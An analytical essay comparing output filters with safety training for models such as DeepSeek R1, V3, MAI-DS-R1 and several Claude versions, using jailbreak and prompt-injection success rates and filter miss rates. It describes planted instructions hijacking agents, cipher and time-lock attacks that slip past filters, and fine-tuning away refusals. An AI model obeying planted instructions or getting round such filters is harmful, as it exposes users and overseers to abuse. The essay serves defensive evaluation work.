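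The number of refusals in a service test gives one clue to how much of the safety comes from the filter. With the filter on, 87.3% of jailbreak prompts to R1 ended in a refusal, compared with 46.5% for V3. R1 gave a safe answer to 8.4% of the prompts, and V3 to about half. With a filter, a host can make a model with less safe weights look nearly as safe as one with safer weights, but its users get far fewer answers.

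The 49.5-point figure applies only to DeepSeek's set of jailbreaks. On the set that Zhou and colleagues used, attacks succeeded more often against V3 than against R1, so it isn't settled which model's weights are less resistant to jailbreaks.

The same thing happens with newer models and a different kind of attack. Anthropic tested whether instructions planted in web pages or files could hijack an agent, and reported the results in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model in July 2026. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with the models' reasoning mode on. The browser safeguards check both what the agent reads and what it tries to do, while the coding safeguards, called probes, check only what it reads.

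| Model | Browser, safeguards off | Browser, safeguards on | Coding, probes off | Coding, probes on | Miss rate of the coding probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 0.08 | 7.03 | 2.09 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 91% |

In a browser without safeguards, attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. With safeguards, no attacks succeeded against either model.

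MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, grades "bare models" and whole "AI systems" in separate lists. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* advises readers to use the grade for the configuration they run. In the list of systems, Mistral Large with a filter on its output has a grade of "Very Good", the second-highest. The page has no grade for Mistral Large alone, so readers can't tell how much of that grade is due to the filter.

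### The order of counting

How much of a filtered service's safety comes from the filter and how much from the weights depends on which protection one counts first.

Microsoft's retraining cut R1's harmful answers on HarmBench from 44.1% to 20.9%. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a host puts both models behind a filter that misses one third of harmful answers. That is close to the miss rate of DeepSeek's filter on direct requests, but nobody has published the figure for Azure's. The four combinations would be:

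| Weights | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Original R1 | 44.1% | 14.7% |
| MAI-DS-R1 | 20.9% | 7.0% |

The filter and retraining together lower the rate by about 37.1 points, but the filter's share of that improvement depends on which is counted first. If the filter comes first, it lowers the rate from 44.1% to 14.7%, a drop of 29.4 points, and retraining removes another 7.7. If retraining comes first, it removes 23.2 points and the filter removes another 13.9. The filter's share is 79% in the first case and 38% in the second.

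DeepSeek's measured results follow the same pattern. The unsafe rate under jailbreaks is 83.6 percentage points lower for V3 with a filter than for R1 without one. The filter accounts for 81.6 of those points if it is added before the model is changed, and 34.1 if it is added afterwards.

Ratios avoid the problem. In the illustration, the filter divides the harmful rate by 3 and retraining divides it by 2.1, regardless of which is applied first. A host comparing the two as investments would do better to use these factors than percentage points.

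The points are still useful to a company that knows which protections it already has. A company that runs R1 with no filter would gain 23.2 points by switching to MAI-DS-R1, while one that already has the filter would gain only 7.7.

### Whether the two protections are independent

The illustration assumes that the filter misses a third of harmful answers from both models. That may be wrong, because retraining changes which harmful answers are left. If Microsoft's training mainly removed blatant ones, which the filter would have caught anyway, the rest would be harder to detect and the filter would miss more than a third of them.

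Retraining helps users behind the filter only if it removes harmful answers that the filter would have missed. With the original R1, the filter misses harmful answers to 14.7% of requests. For MAI-DS-R1, that figure stays the same if retraining removed only answers that the filter would have caught, and falls to zero if it removed every answer that the filter would have missed. The true figure for MAI-DS-R1 with this filter could be anywhere from 0% to 14.7%, assuming that retraining created no new harmful answers.

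Nobody appears to have published results for all four combinations, with R1 and MAI-DS-R1 each tested with and without a filter. Microsoft was well placed to do so because it had both models' answers to 320 HarmBench requests and could have run its own filter over the requests and answers.

The nearest evidence comes from other models and is mixed. Under jailbreaks, the filter misses roughly the same share of unsafe answers from V3 as from R1. Applying R1's miss rate to V3 predicts that 1.8% of prompts would end in an unsafe answer, and DeepSeek measured 2.3%. In Anthropic's coding test, the probes missed about 30% of successful attacks on three models but 91% of those on Mythos 5. Successful attacks on Mythos 5 were rare, falling from about 36 to 33 in 8,000 attempts with the probes, so chance may explain some of the difference.

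The miss rate also depends on the setting. When Anthropic tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, the probes missed 72% of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8, compared with 30% in coding. A filter that works well in one product may be much less effective in another, even with the same weights.

Attacks that get past the filter may also work best on the model. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers robots that use a language model to plan their actions. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner and no guardrail, 41.9% of malicious instructions led to physical harm in the test. The best guardrail let 22.5% of attacks past. If an attack's chance of causing harm were unrelated to whether it got past the guardrail, about 9.4% of malicious instructions would have led to harm (22.5% of 41.9%), but 15.1% did.

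A host could make this mistake with its own figures by multiplying the model's failure rate by the share of all attacks that get past the filter. The correct multiplier is the share of *successful* attacks that get past it, which was 36% for the robots.

### Who is protected

A filter protects people only where someone runs it, so a copy of the model running without one has only the protection trained into its weights. The table compares filters and safer weights in four situations.

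| Situation | Does the filter help? | Do safer weights help? |
|---|---|---|
| A person uses an application on a filtered host | Yes, except for what it misses | Yes, though the filter would have caught some of the same answers |
| A customer turns the filter off or never sets one up | No | Yes |
| Someone downloads the weights | Only if they add a filter | Yes, unless they train the refusals away |
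| An agent reads instructions that an attacker planted | Only if it checks what the agent reads or does | Only if the training covered such attacks |

The filter and the model's weights both help protect people who use a filtered application, but those people can't control either one, because the developer can loosen the filter and the host can change the model.

If a customer opts out of the filter, the only protection left is the model's trained refusals, whether the customer is a moderator with a good reason or someone who wants harmful answers.

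Someone who downloads R1 is in much the same position, but can also alter the model, including by fine-tuning it, which DeepSeek warns could undo its safety training. The company also warns in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model's reasoning ability makes dangerous plans, such as one for manufacturing explosives, more practical to carry out.

Planted instructions are a different problem because the text may look harmless. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" contains no violence or hate, so a filter for harmful content is unlikely to block it. To catch it, the filter would have to detect that the instruction came from a web page and not from the user. Ordinary safety training may not help either, since it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and this one looks routine. The weakness NIST found in agents built on R1-0528 is therefore hard to fix with a general-purpose filter or with retraining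 like Microsoft's.

Training a model to resist planted instructions can help. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks and cut their success rate by about 47% on average without external defences, though more than half of the previously successful attacks would still work. The improvement extended to a calendar scenario that wasn't in the training data.

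These situations can be combined into one estimate. Suppose a share $q$ of all harmful prompts goes to copies of the model that have no filter. The overall rate of unsafe responses is then

$$u \times \left[(1 - q)\,m + q\right]$$

If 10% of attackers used an unfiltered copy of R1, then by DeepSeek's jailbreak figures, 1,000 attempts would produce about 39 unsafe answers from the 900 on the filtered service and about 86 from the other 100. A perfect filter would prevent only the 39 on the filtered service. Weights that resisted jailbreaks as well as V3's did in the same test would prevent about 67 across both groups. The 10% is invented, and attackers probably prefer unfiltered copies, which would make the real share higher.

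### The case for relying on filters

Speed is the main practical argument for filters. When a new jailbreak circulates, a host can add a rule the same day, and every application that uses the filter is covered. Retraining a model as large as R1 takes far more computing power, and the developer then has to check that the model hasn't lost other abilities. Retraining also doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

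A host with dozens of models from other companies can't retrain them all, but it can keep using the same filter as models change, as Microsoft did for R1, MAI-DS-R1 and the DeepSeek models that followed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes monitoring and intervention tools as simple to implement and nearly universal among the most advanced systems, but also describes monitors as imperfect and open to attack.

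Critics can reply that although a filter can run on any model, it doesn't work equally well on all of them, as Anthropic's results suggest. Filters also have drawbacks for ordinary users. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compares several and finds that some block too much, including harmless text that resembles harmful text. In one of its tests, the filters' average delays ranged from 0.04 to 3.7 seconds. Over-blocking is a problem for R1's users, but even the longest of these delays may hardly matter to them because the model can spend minutes reasoning.

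*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of code that is quick to make but slow to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction inside the puzzle. The model has enough computing time to solve it and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. A second proof covers filters on responses, including filters that run for longer than the model. Both proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

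The proofs show that such models can exist but don't show that R1 is one of them, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that attacks that once looked artificial have caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Their result rules out a guarantee that filters will always work, but a host that wants to stop 95% of known jailbreaks can still do so.

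Something similar already happens on a smaller scale when an attacker writes a request in a cipher that a reasoning model can decode but a simple defence can't. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) compares retrained models and added defences on small distilled versions of R1. One added defence rewords each prompt before the model sees it. With that defence, an 8-billion-parameter version gave harmful final answers in 10% of cases under GCG, the automated attack that relies on a precise string of text, and in 84% under Mousetrap, which uses cipher-like prompts. Rewording changes the exact text that GCG needs, but it may leave Mousetrap's puzzles intact.

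DeepSeek's filter is better placed than most to judge R1's answers because its reviewer, V3, is as large as R1. But R1 can write thousands of tokens of reasoning while V3 writes only a short analysis, so R1 may still work out something that V3 doesn't.

### The case for safer weights

The argument for safer weights is that they protect people who use the model without a host's filter. They also keep working during filter outages, which Microsoft warns can happen on Azure. A well-trained model can also explain the risk or offer a safe alternative, while a filter can only return a notice that the content was blocked.

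The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that people who have a model's weights and the skill to fine-tune it can often undo its safety training, and that many altered models with their safeguards disabled are already in circulation. Developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge in a way that resists further training, but according to the *Singapore Consensus*, the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning by an attacker.

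A skilled and well-equipped attacker can fine-tune the refusals out of R1's weights, but this takes expensive hardware for a model of its size, and many people who misuse a model will use it as they find it. A filter on a private copy is easier to remove, and the *Singapore Consensus* describes disabling one as trivial. Refusals in the weights are weak protection for a downloaded model, but better than nothing.

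A developer can make a model's weights harder to tamper with by removing dangerous material from its original training data. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an experiment in which researchers did this with text about biological hazards. The model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added afterwards. It isn't yet clear which other subjects this works for, and a model that has never read about pathogens may be less useful to a biologist.

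Only DeepSeek could have kept unwanted knowledge out of R1 from the start. Microsoft and Perplexity worked from finished weights, which already contained whatever the base model had learned, though they could make R1 less likely to share it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers increasingly combine filters with safety training, but that attackers still often succeed. The two can be combined only where someone controls the service. The report describes fundamental limits on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor models with public weights.
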